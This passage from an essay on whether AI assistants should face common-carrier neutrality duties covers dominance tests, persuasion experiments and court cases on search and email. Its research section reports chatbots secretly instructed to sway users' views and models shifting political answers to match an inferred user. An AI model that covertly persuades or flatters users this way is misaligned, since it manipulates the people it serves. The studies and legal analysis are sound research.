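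Default placement has not determined which assistant leads the market so far. ChatGPT has more than twice Gemini's web traffic, although OpenAI has no phone operating system or major search engine to promote it. Gemini's monthly app users are less likely than Claude's to use the app on a given day, according to Similarweb, as one would expect if some people open Gemini mainly because it is already on their device.

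When someone relies on a single assistant, a newspaper or policy institute can reach them only through that assistant, which leaves it in a weaker position than the user. Srinivasan cites studies that link AI summaries in search to fewer clicks on the pages below them. Google is the strongest candidate for a bottleneck because it writes the summary and ranks the links that the summary pushes down. The market-power argument is therefore stronger for a source duty on Google than for an access duty on OpenAI.

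Being able to choose among companies also helps users less if the products are similar. Most models lean the same way on most tests, so someone who leaves ChatGPT over its politics may find similar politics elsewhere. A campaign group that one provider turns away could likewise face a similar rule at another. Ordinary competition law offers little help in either case, because the problem can arise even if none of these companies is dominant.

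Kuenzler and Schmid expect the situation to get worse because assistants may become the main way people use the internet, choosing services for users as well as answering their questions. A user who lets an assistant decide which news sites to read gives it much more control than one who asks it for a summary. Today's overlap between ChatGPT and Google users suggests that this shift is still some way off.

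### What "dominant" could mean in law

A duty that applied only to dominant assistants would need a test of dominance, and the choice of test would largely determine which assistants the duty covered.

Market share is the obvious test. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% certainly wasn't enough. The European Court of Justice uses a lower threshold. Since *AKZO* in 1991, it has treated a 50% share as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. By these standards, ChatGPT would be dominant in Europe if the court counted web visits, but possibly not if it counted apps. In the United States, it would have a strong defence by either measure, but a weaker one if the judge preferred Graphite's figure, which gives ChatGPT 81% of sessions.

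All those figures depend on counting assistants as a market of their own. OpenAI could reply that people also get political information from search engines. ClawBeat reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google. If the market were search-like queries on those two services, ChatGPT's share would be about one-sixth, and Google would be the dominant company.

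Courts also ask whether a high share is likely to last. This would help OpenAI, because one competitor's share of web visits grew fivefold in a year, which makes it hard to call the market closed. Such rapid changes would complicate a statute with a fixed threshold, since a provider could cross it several times during a case.

Legislators can avoid the argument over markets by counting users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This test is easy to administer, but it measures popularity rather than dominance. Several competing assistants could exceed the threshold at once, even if their users could switch between them at will.

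A bottleneck test would check directly whether people have a workable alternative. It fits the common-carrier analogy best but is the hardest to apply, because the answer differs for users, deployers and publishers. Counts of visits and app users also leave out deployers. A voter who asks a bank's or a newspaper's chatbot may get answers from OpenAI's model without appearing in ChatGPT's figures.

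### Experiments with models that try to persuade

Research on political influence by software began with search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) showed 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India search results about candidates, and ranked some of the results to favour one candidate. They reported that a biased ranking could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that many participants didn't notice the bias. In the early experiments, though, Americans read about an Australian election, so they had few existing opinions to overcome.

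In the largest experiments on chatbots, researchers assign a model a side and instruct it to persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by almost 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded best when they included many factual claims in their replies, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

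*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The effects were about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, presumably because Americans had already heard more about their candidates.

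People who change their opinion in a survey may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Some first chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get their signature, while others chatted about something neutral. The persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one of the paper's two studies and 19.7 in the other.

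Of the set-ups tested, supplying information about the issue changed attitudes most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. If elections work the same way, an assistant might affect whether people vote more than whom they support, and a study that measures only opinions would miss that effect. Elections may differ, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and the researchers paid everyone to sit through the conversation.

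A larger market share doesn't necessarily mean more influence either. Chen, Kalla and Le had models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argue about the minimum wage and immigration in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Velez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than the others. Claude nevertheless has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

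### Models that lean without trying to persuade

None of this directly measures the effect of a political lean in ordinary use, where people ask questions of a model that hasn't been instructed to change their minds.

A model with a political identity but no instruction to persuade is closer to an ordinary assistant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) let 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to a liberal, conservative or unmodified chatbot. Participants gave their views on obscure policy questions and then, playing a mayor, divided a city's budget. Those who had talked to a slanted chatbot moved toward its side, even when it was the opposite of their own. The researchers had deliberately made these chatbots much more partisan than a normal product.

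In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates over five exchanges with unmodified versions of Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The researchers did not tell the models to favour any candidate. The Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 points before the conversations to 4.6 points afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that a model's unprompted political lean can change stated voting intentions. However, the models are now old, and the participants discussed the election because the researchers asked them to.

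An assistant's political lean may also vary with the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on survey questions that divide the parties. With standard prompts, all six answered more like Democrats. When the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican, their answers moved right by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six crossed to the Republican side. An assistant that has learned a user's politics from months of conversation might also shift its answers toward them. It would then reinforce what conservatives and liberals already think, which is a different problem from pulling the whole country to the left.

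An assistant has less influence over people who think it is biased. In an experiment with 2,144 participants, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had a chatbot try to correct people's misconceptions. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their party. This gives some support to a duty to disclose bias, but the people in this experiment were resisting a correction.

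### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Almost all of these studies paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when nobody steers people into one. They built a general-purpose chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

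One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The main period ran for eight weeks, from August to September 2026.

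The hidden campaign shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion in the sample), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open argument shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure, the open argument shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign shifted it by one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

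Lack of opportunity was one cause. Even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But people who did encounter the argument hardly changed their views either, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgeting is weak persuasion. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical hidden-campaign conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

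Even with this light touch, people in the hidden-campaign group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial check on manipulation. The check looks weak, since the group's trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent showed no detectable fall. However, the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week, which may have kept the number of messages up.

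This is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing opinion on an issue by quietly editing a system prompt. It is weaker evidence about a lean that comes from training, because that lean doesn't depend on a chance to bring up basic income. It appears in the model's answer when a user raises a political topic.

A smaller experiment within the same study comes closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It took a more positive view of social media with some participants and gave the others a balanced account of the advantages and drawbacks. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So one slanted answer to a question someone asked may shift attitudes more than weeks of hints. The total effect in politics depends on how often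 people ask such questions.

### From opinions to votes

None of these experiments measured votes in a real election, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. In AP-NORC's poll, 10% of adults had used AI, or planned to, in deciding how to vote. If they all voted, and their assistants moved them as much as in Potter's experiment, where the Democratic lead grew by 3.9 points, the national margin would change by about 0.4 points. With the 3% implied by Pew's survey, it would change by about 0.1 points.

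Both figures are probably too high. Potter's participants spent a whole conversation on the candidates, and Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are the hardest to change. Local races could be an exception, because voters often know nothing about the candidates. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommended candidates before the midterms and also got facts about voting wrong.

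A tenth of a percentage point can decide an election. In Florida in 2000, that would have been about 6,000 votes, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537. Campaign advertising can also decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues estimate that their hidden campaign had about the same effect as an advertisement. But both parties buy advertisements, so the effects partly cancel out. If most assistants lean the same way, there may be nothing to offset their effect.

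## What did common carriers owe the public, and why?

Medieval English law treated some occupations as "public callings", whose members had to serve anyone who asked. The first reported case, in 1348, concerned a ferryman, and by the seventeenth century the duty also bound innkeepers, farriers and carriers of goods. An Ohio appeals court traced this history in a June 2026 ruling on Google, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules*. A traveller who reached a river at nightfall couldn't shop around for a boat, so a ferryman who refused passengers could leave them stranded.

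Carriers owed this duty to their customers. American law once required radio and television stations to be fair in what they themselves broadcast, but Congress had expressly excluded those stations from common carriage.

### From ferries to telephones

The doctrine's modern form owes much to a case about Chicago's grain warehouses. Illinois set maximum storage rates, and the owners argued that this violated their constitutional right to due process. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld the rates, holding that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community. The warehouses charged a toll on every bushel that passed through them, so the state could require that the toll be reasonable. Because the warehouses stored grain rather than carrying it, the ruling allowed legislatures to regulate businesses that were not carriers.

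Congress then applied carrier duties to one industry at a time. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 covered railroads, the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 added telegraph and telephone companies, and the Communications Act of 1934 put those companies under a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Statutes like these have mostly determined who counts as a common carrier since the late nineteenth century, according to law professor Blake Reid's *Uncommon Carriage* (2024).

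Where no statute applies, courts can use an older two-part test. In Ohio's version, a common carrier transports other people or their property for hire, and it holds itself out to the public as willing to serve everyone alike. The Ohio court said the core of the first part is receiving someone's property and delivering it unaltered. A parcel company clearly does this, but an AI assistant's reply is harder to fit because it isn't something the user gave the assistant to deliver.

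### What the duty required

A common carrier had to provide service on reasonable request, charge reasonable rates and avoid unjust discrimination. The word "unjust" left plenty of room for exceptions. The Supreme Court held in 1892 that the Interstate Commerce Act did not forbid every difference in treatment, and it accepted mileage-based discounts and separate wholesale and retail services. An 1848 New York law required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they received them, but allowed newspapers to send news of general interest ahead of other messages.

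For telephone companies, courts and the FCC developed three questions, which Reid notes they have not applied very strictly:

1. Did two customers receive a similar enough service?
2. Did the company give them different terms?
3. Can the company justify the difference as reasonable?

Suppose a provider sold the same model to a group that supports voter ID and a group that opposes it, but gave one of them slower service. Both groups would be buying the same service on different terms, so the case would depend on why the provider treated them differently. Heavier use by the group with slower service might be a good reason, but dislike of its views would not.

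The effect of a neutrality duty would depend largely on how readily the regulator accepted a company's reasons for a restriction. In the 1950s, AT&T forbade customers to use the Hush-A-Phone, a rubber cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy. The FCC accepted AT&T's argument that the device harmed the network and allowed the ban, but an appeals court overturned the decision. An AI provider could similarly describe a political restriction as a safety measure, and the regulator would have to judge whether the danger was real.

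Carriers could also refuse some illegal uses. Courts let telephone companies cut off illegal gambling operations, and sometimes the law required them to. But in 1949 a federal court distinguished refusing service for criminal purposes from refusing a customer for bad character. Courts disagreed about defamatory messages. One held in 1940 that telegraph companies had an implicit duty to send them, while others held companies liable for sending them knowingly.

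Common carriers could not refuse customers because of their opinions. Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, points out that FedEx may not refuse to ship an extremist publisher's books, and that Verizon may not cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting phone line, even if the Klan advertises the number. Carriers may still speak for themselves, for instance by enclosing political messages with customers' bills. A newspaper, by contrast, may reject the Klan's advertisement, because people read newspapers partly for their editors' judgment.

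Reid notes that general bans on unjust discrimination protected unpopular customers, but that it is unclear whether any historical carriage law specifically targeted viewpoint discrimination. Texas's 2021 law against viewpoint "censorship" by social media companies was therefore new in this respect, though its supporters presented it as traditional common carriage.

Carriers had to provide service on reasonable request, so an AI provider under the full duty might have to justify even a ban on campaigning that applies to every party. Rate regulation would be easier to apply to deployers, who pay for the models they use, than to people using the free version of ChatGPT, because, as the Ohio court observed, a free service has no rate for a judge to review.

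### Why the law imposed it

Courts and scholars have given several reasons for these duties, and each would lead to a different rule for assistants.

The economic argument is that customers need protection when a company has no competitors. Christopher Yoo, a law professor whose work Reid builds on, thinks natural monopoly may be the most coherent theoretical basis for common carriage. But this theory describes the law poorly, because carriers that faced competition still owed the duty, while companies that dominated other industries, such as selling eyeglasses or making candy, did not. Among assistants, the argument would apply mainly to ChatGPT, and the duty might lapse if Gemini or Claude caught up. Users can switch assistants easily and many already use more than one, which would count against imposing the duty at all.

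Volokh makes a political argument that applies even without a monopoly. Cell phone companies face strong competition, but they still may not drop customers for their views. He argues that large companies should not be able to use economic power to gain political power, and that in a close election even small interference with one side's speech could matter. That would justify an access duty for every large provider. But he thinks that while a law could require social media companies to host posts without viewpoint discrimination, the companies have a constitutional right to choose which posts to recommend. Writing an answer involves even more choice than recommending a post, so his argument offers little support for an answer duty.

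*Munn* rested on the community's reliance on the warehouses. An assistant with a billion users could meet that description even if it had strong competitors. But so could supermarkets and pharmacies, and Yoo objects that almost any business affects the public interest. Reliance may therefore be a good reason for a legislature to consider regulation, but it doesn't help much in choosing which companies to regulate or what to require of them.

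A third tradition bases the duty on the company's own conduct. A business that invites the whole public to use its service should not then turn away people it dislikes. Reid explains that this reasoning can become circular. If a company owes the duty only because it serves everyone, it can escape the duty by refusing some customers.

Judges faced this problem with broadband in 2017. One wrote that rules against blocking websites did not apply to an internet provider that clearly told its customers it was offering a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, objected that this reduced the rules to a "simple prohibition against false advertising". If the first judge's reading were applied to AI, a provider could openly sell a conservative or progressive assistant, and the neutrality duty would in effect be a disclosure duty, binding only providers that claimed to be neutral.

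Volokh replies that carriers couldn't escape their duties so easily. For example, the law barred railroads from discriminating by race even before Congress expressly prohibited it. He thinks the better test is whether a company routinely decides case by case whom to serve. Most AI providers would probably count as carriers under that test when they open accounts, because they accept nearly anyone who agrees to their standard terms. But they decide separately what to write in response to each request.

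The last justification is that carriers took on the duty in exchange for a privilege. Adam Candeub, a law professor who later advised Texas in defending its social media law, gives several examples. AT&T agreed to connect smaller telephone networks to its own in return for the settlement of an antitrust suit. Cable companies provided channels for public use in return for exclusive franchises and the use of public land. Reid objects that the government can't declare afterwards that a company accepted a bargain, and cites Yoo's view that the terms must appear in the licence or franchise.

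AI providers need no licence or franchise to offer an assistant, so there is no obvious existing bargain to enforce, but Congress could create one. Volokh considers a law that would give social media companies immunity from certain lawsuits only for functions they agreed to run as common carriers. A similar law for AI providers would let each company choose whether to accept the duty in exchange for immunity, but the companies that most wanted to shape political answers could decline.

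### The end of federal net neutrality rules

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging for faster delivery. The FCC could impose them only if it classified broadband companies as common carriers, which depended on the disputed question of whether the companies transmit information or do something with it.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". It defines an information service as one that offers the capability to generate, store, transform, process or retrieve information, among other things. A company that sells telecommunications to the public is a common carrier for that part of its business, but the Act bars the FCC from treating an information service as a common carrier.

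The FCC classified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, as an information service in 2018, and as telecommunications again in 2024. An appeals court upheld the first two decisions, although they contradicted each other, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished that rule in June 2024. On 2 January 2025, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, therefore interpreted the law for itself in *In re MCP No. 185* and held that broadband is an information service. The judges reasoned that broadband qualifies because it offers customers the capability to retrieve stored information, such as films from Netflix and posts from Facebook.

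The FCC warned that this logic would also make telephone service an information service, since callers obtain information from the people they speak to. The Sixth Circuit answered that the Act refers to stored data, while a telephone company only transmits what a speaker creates during the call.

The ruling had little immediate effect on consumers because the 2024 order had never come into force, as Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* explains. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that the groups defending the rules decided that August not to appeal. State net neutrality laws still apply. California plans to accept $1.8 billion in federal broadband money and keep enforcing its own law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

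An assistant fits the definition of an information service more easily than broadband does. Everyone in the case agreed that websites and online applications provide information services, and the FCC's examples included "machine learning capabilities". An assistant also generates and transforms information, while a broadband company mostly moves it. So the FCC probably could not make ChatGPT a common carrier under the current Act. Congress could write a new law for assistants, subject to the First Amendment.

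Someone can support one kind of neutrality rule and oppose another. FCC commissioners Brendan Carr, whom President Trump later chose as chair, and Nathan Simington opposed the broadband rules but defended Texas's social media law in *The First Amendment Does Not Prohibit The Government From Addressing Big Tech*. They argued that the largest platforms have market power, that the FCC had made no such finding about broadband companies, and that platforms mainly pass along other people's posts. Even if they are right about social media, the last argument doesn't apply to an assistant that writes its own replies.

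### Three separate questions

Reid argues there is no single body of common-carriage law to apply to internet companies. People who invoke common carriage tend to treat three questions as one: whether a company is a common carrier, what rules it must follow, and whether the First Amendment permits those rules. American media law has combined the answers in very different ways.

| Medium | Common carrier? | What the law required | First Amendment outcome |
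|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Yes | Serve customers without unjust discrimination | Companies have seldom objected |
| Broadcasting | No | Cover opposing sides of controversial issues | Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 |
| Florida newspapers | No | Print replies from candidates they had attacked | Supreme Court struck it down in 1974 |
| Cable television | No | Carry local broadcast stations | Supreme Court upheld it in 1997 |
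| Broadband | Changed with the FCC's classification | Do not block or slow lawful content | Appeals court upheld it in 2016; the 2025 ruling turned on the statute |

The cable rule is the closest of these to a source duty, because it required companies to carry outside channels they might have preferred to drop. Congress wanted to protect local stations, and the rule didn't require political balance among the channels.

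A statute that declared ChatGPT a common carrier would still have to specify whether OpenAI must accept every customer, answer even-handedly or display certain sources. Reid recommends starting with a specific problem instead of a historical label, giving the example of discrimination against dog owners. A local internet monopoly that refused to connect them would do serious harm, but a forum for cat owners that removed pictures of dogs would not, since dog owners could easily start their own. Applying this approach to AI would mean treating a cloud company's refusal to host a party's chatbot separately from an assistant's slanted account of the party's policies.

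His scepticism is a weaker objection to a narrow access duty. The rules for railroads, telegraphs and telephones differed in many details, but all prohibited some forms of discrimination between customers. A law that stopped AI providers from closing accounts over political opinions would have clear precedents.

### The fairness doctrine

The closest American precedent for an answer duty is the fairness doctrine. By 1940 the FCC was telling radio stations to present all sides of important public questions "fairly, objectively and without bias", and it formalized the policy in 1949. Stations had to cover controversial issues and give opposing views a chance to be heard. Under a later rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's character had to send that person a script, tape or summary of it within a week and offer them airtime to respond.

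A telephone company can connect every caller without knowing what any of them will say, but under the fairness doctrine a broadcaster had to decide which issues were controversial and which sides deserved airtime. The FCC then had to judge those decisions. Reid writes that many broadcasters did not know how to apply the doctrine. Reid also cites the media scholar Victor Pickard, who defends it, arguing that it made stations more alert to bias and gave local communities a way to hold them accountable.

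The fairness doctrine rested on the scarcity of radio frequencies. Only a limited number of stations could broadcast without interfering with one another, so the government licensed them and could attach conditions to their licences. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Red Lion* in 1969. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987 and repealed it in 2011. AI assistants don't compete for limited frequencies, and their providers have no broadcasting licence that a regulator could refuse to renew.

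Monitoring an assistant would also be harder, because its answers are mostly private, whereas anyone could listen to a station's programmes and complain. But under the fairness doctrine, a station could balance one programme with another. Under an answer duty, an assistant could likewise be judged on its replies to both sides taken together, as in paired-prompt tests.

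## Would courts treat an AI assistant as a common carrier?

Courts probably would not treat an AI assistant as a common carrier without a new statute. Plaintiffs have tried to impose neutrality duties on search engines and email services, and Google and its Chinese counterpart Baidu have won the main cases. An assistant receives private messages, as an email service does, and answers questions, as a search engine does. But it writes the answers itself, so it is less like a telephone company than either of them. A court would find it easier to apply carrier rules to how a provider accepts requests than to what its assistant writes back.

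### Early cases on search rankings

The first search lawsuits were not based on common carriage. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites sued after Google lowered its PageRank, a score based largely on links from other sites. Search King said Google had done this to hurt its business. A federal court assumed this was true but still dismissed the case. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about a website's significance, that such an opinion cannot be proved false, and that the First Amendment protects it.

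In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), New York writers who supported democracy in China sued Baidu for leaving their work out of the search results it showed in the United States. In effect, they asked the court to enforce a source duty. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and dismissed the case. The alleged political motive helped Baidu, because deciding which political ideas to promote is central to an editor's job.

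The law professor Eric Goldman's *Is Google's Search Engine a "Common Carrier"?* (2022) lists three more rulings from 2007 to 2017 that protected search engines' editorial discretion, though a higher court vacated one on other grounds. Some of the legal theory came from the industry. The *Zhang* opinion cited a 2012 paper on search and free speech by Volokh and Donald Falk, and Volokh disclosed on The Volokh Conspiracy that Google had commissioned it.

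### Ohio's trial judge rules both ways

In 2021, Dave Yost, then Ohio's attorney general, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier. His complaint was commercial. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022), Google was steering users to its own products in markets such as travel reservations and shopping, even when other companies' products topped the results. The case also drew political interest. MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results* reports that J. D. Vance, who had not yet held public office, urged the judge to rule against Google.

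In May 2022 Judge James Schuck refused to dismiss Ohio's claim that Google is a common carrier. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling only allowed Ohio to go on to gather evidence. Schuck reasoned that information is now often as valuable as goods, and that the law had already adapted to telegraphs and telephones. He thought users might be compensating Google with their data, and that Google's stated mission of making the world's information universally accessible might amount to an offer to serve everyone.

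He also saw little risk that users would mistake search results for Google's own speech. If someone searches for a speech by Donald Trump and gets a link to it on YouTube, he wrote, no rational person would conclude that Google endorses Trump. An assistant's provider could use the same reasoning in its own defense, because a user who asks ChatGPT what was wrong with the speech gets criticism in ChatGPT's words and may well attribute it to ChatGPT or OpenAI.

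Schuck did dismiss a second claim, that Google was a public utility. Ohio put Google's share of search at 90%, but he thought other search engines would take its place if it closed, and that typing in a different web address was a "minimal inconvenience". People who dislike ChatGPT can switch to another assistant about as easily.

Three years later, after reviewing the evidence, Schuck ruled for Google. *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)* (Goldman, 2025) reproduces the main passages. Schuck wrote that a carrier moves other people's products, whereas Google creates its own by compiling a new results page for every query. Ohio conceded that internet providers, not Google, carry the query to Google and the results page back to the user.

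Ohio argued that Google serves everyone indifferently because anyone who types a query gets a page of results. Schuck focused on the results themselves, which Google openly selects and ranks. "A common carrier does not select the person or product it carries," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Ohio AG Presses To Reinstate Suit Against Google Over Search Results*. Both sides could make the same arguments about an assistant. Almost anyone can open an account, which supports Ohio's view, but the provider's model selects content separately for each reply, which supports Schuck's.

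### The Republican Party and the spam folder

Email looks like an easier case for a plaintiff, because an email service delivers messages that somebody else wrote. The Republican National Committee (RNC) alleged that from February to September 2022, Gmail sent its messages to users' spam folders for a short period at the end of each month, when the party's fundraising does best. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports that the complaint cited a university study in which Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8% of Democratic ones. Google denied any political motive and said the same algorithm handled the Democrats' email.

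The RNC sued under a California statute that covers any business offering to carry "persons, property, or messages", so, unlike Ohio, it did not have to argue that information counts as property. The trial judge still dismissed the claim, reasoning that Gmail only receives and stores emails, while the computers along the network carry them.

In its appeal brief, the Republican National Committee (2025) replied that carrier status under the statute depends on what a company offers the public, not on how its technology works. Telegrams used to pass over several companies' lines too. One from Oakland, California, to Yerington, Nevada, changed companies at Wabuska, and each company was a carrier. The brief added that carrier status would not stop Google from filtering real spam, just as a mail carrier can refuse to carry a bomb. It also quoted Google's lawyer, who said in answer to the trial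 judge's question that Google had no legitimate business interest in discriminating by political belief.

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The decision is not binding precedent, and it left most of these points unsettled. The judges called the relationship between Google and someone who sends email to a Gmail user "an imperfect fit" for the law of carriers and passengers. They held that even if Google was a carrier, spam filtering is a service to Gmail's users, and the RNC didn't claim to be a Gmail user. A claim under California's civil rights law failed for much the same reason. The court also worried that Google might filter less spam if it owed senders a duty of care.

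If other courts follow this reasoning, a claim against an AI provider could depend on who brings it. A campaign group whose account OpenAI closed because of the group's politics would be a customer, so its claim would not fail for the reason the RNC's did. It would still have to show that OpenAI carries something. A newspaper that ChatGPT never cites, or a candidate whom it describes unfairly, would be in the RNC's position, complaining about a service that the company provides to other people. The ruling is therefore more of a problem for a source duty than for an access duty.

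### A religious website in Virginia

Thomas Richards, who runs a religious website critical of the Catholic Church, sued Google for at least $544 million, claiming it had buried his site since the Vatican launched a YouTube channel in 2009. Judge Michael Urbanski dismissed the case, *Richards v. Google LLC*, in February 2026.

Richards relied on Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Thomas had written that history supports regulating communications networks much like traditional carriers. Urbanski answered that the law "may someday reflect the argument", but did not yet make Google a carrier. In Virginia a carrier has to transport people or commodities, even if only a very short distance. The state's courts once held that a hotel was a carrier because it ran an elevator. Urbanski adopted Schuck's finding that Google instead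 makes its own product.

*Richards* is less informative about carrier law than a stronger lawsuit might have been, because Urbanski found many of the allegations speculative and Richards had sued sixteen years after the event that he said started the dispute. But the ruling on Section 230 could matter for AI. That federal law stops people from suing online services as the publisher of somebody else's content. Urbanski held that it barred Richards's state-law claims, such as defamation, because other people had written the pages that Google ranked. An AI provider would find it harder to use that defence for sentences that its own model wrote. A provider that argues that an answer is its own product may therefore escape carrier status but become easier to sue over the answer's content.

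### The Ohio appeal

Ohio told the appeals court that nothing in the law requires a carrier's cargo to be physical. Google replied that a search engine would be useless if it returned every matching website. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that the presiding judge, Andrew King, raised AI himself at the April 2026 hearing. He wondered whether a win for the state could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, because they seemed to make similar decisions about content.

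King and two colleagues ruled for Google on 8 June. They didn't decide whether AI assistants are common carriers, but most of their reasoning would apply to assistants.

On the first part of Ohio's two-part test, whether a business carries anything for others, the court rejected the state's comparison between Google and a telephone company. It considered the user's query and Google's results separately. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Google had to transmit the query, which is in the user's own words, fairly and unaltered, but Ohio was complaining about the results. Google creates the results page by consulting its index, ranking and filtering what it finds, and assembling a new response, while traditional common carriers, the court wrote, "do not create the cargo they transport." The page is neither the user's property nor a third party's content in its original form.

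An assistant writes more of what it delivers than a search engine does. A Google search for information on voter ID might return links to a state election office and a conservative policy institute. Google chose the order, but a user who clicks on the institute's link gets the page as the institute wrote it. An assistant might combine the two sources in three paragraphs that neither of them wrote. If ranking links is enough to make a results page Google's own product, then writing those paragraphs must make them the assistant company's own product too. Ohio also filed its suit before Google put AI summaries above its links, so the court rejected carrier status for a version of search that was closer than today's to simply delivering other people's content.

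An access duty would apply to the user's request, which consists of the user's own words. A provider that refused or slowed a request because of the user's politics would be discriminating before its model had written anything, and a judge could stop this without reading the assistant's answers. But the comparison with a common carrier is imperfect, because a telephone company carries a call to another person, while a request to an assistant usually goes no further than the model. The provider is more like an innkeeper, who had to admit travellers but didn't transport them.

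Some newer uses come closer to common carriage. An assistant acting as an agent can email a user's letter to a member of Congress. If the assistant refused because the letter supported voter ID, it would be doing roughly what a telephone company may not do, which is refuse to carry a message because of the views it expresses.

The judges focused on price when they applied the second part of the test, whether a business holds itself out to serve everyone alike. They wrote that because Google doesn't charge people to search, a judge enforcing non-discrimination would have to regulate the content and order of the results.

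This objection is weaker against an access duty for AI providers, because subscribers and deployers do pay. A judge could compare what two deployers paid with the speed and capacity each received, which would be a fairly ordinary carrier dispute. Payment makes no difference to an answer duty, because the judge would still have to decide whether an answer about abortion was even-handed.

The price argument is also the less convincing of the court's two arguments. Carriers had to accept customers as well as charge them fairly, and a judge doesn't need to know the price to tell that a company has turned someone away. Schuck's earlier suggestion that users pay with their data would weaken the argument further. But the finding that Google makes its own product does not depend on price, and the court treated that finding as enough to defeat Ohio's claim.

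Ohio's last argument was that Google had become too important to go unregulated. The judges agreed that Google has "enormous influence over the flow of information", but held that neither a large market share nor ubiquity makes a business a common carrier. A plaintiff who relied on the common law alone would therefore gain little by pointing to ChatGPT's billion users.

Yost had left office before the ruling. The usual 45-day deadline for asking Ohio's Supreme Court to take a case passed in July, and no further appeal has been reported.

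### Arguments for stretching the doctrine

Ohio was right that a common carrier can carry information. Telephone companies have been common carriers for more than a century, and all they carry is speech. A court that rejected carrier status for ChatGPT only because it deals in information would ignore that history. The word "unaltered" is a bigger obstacle, because an assistant's reply contains few, if any, of the user's words.

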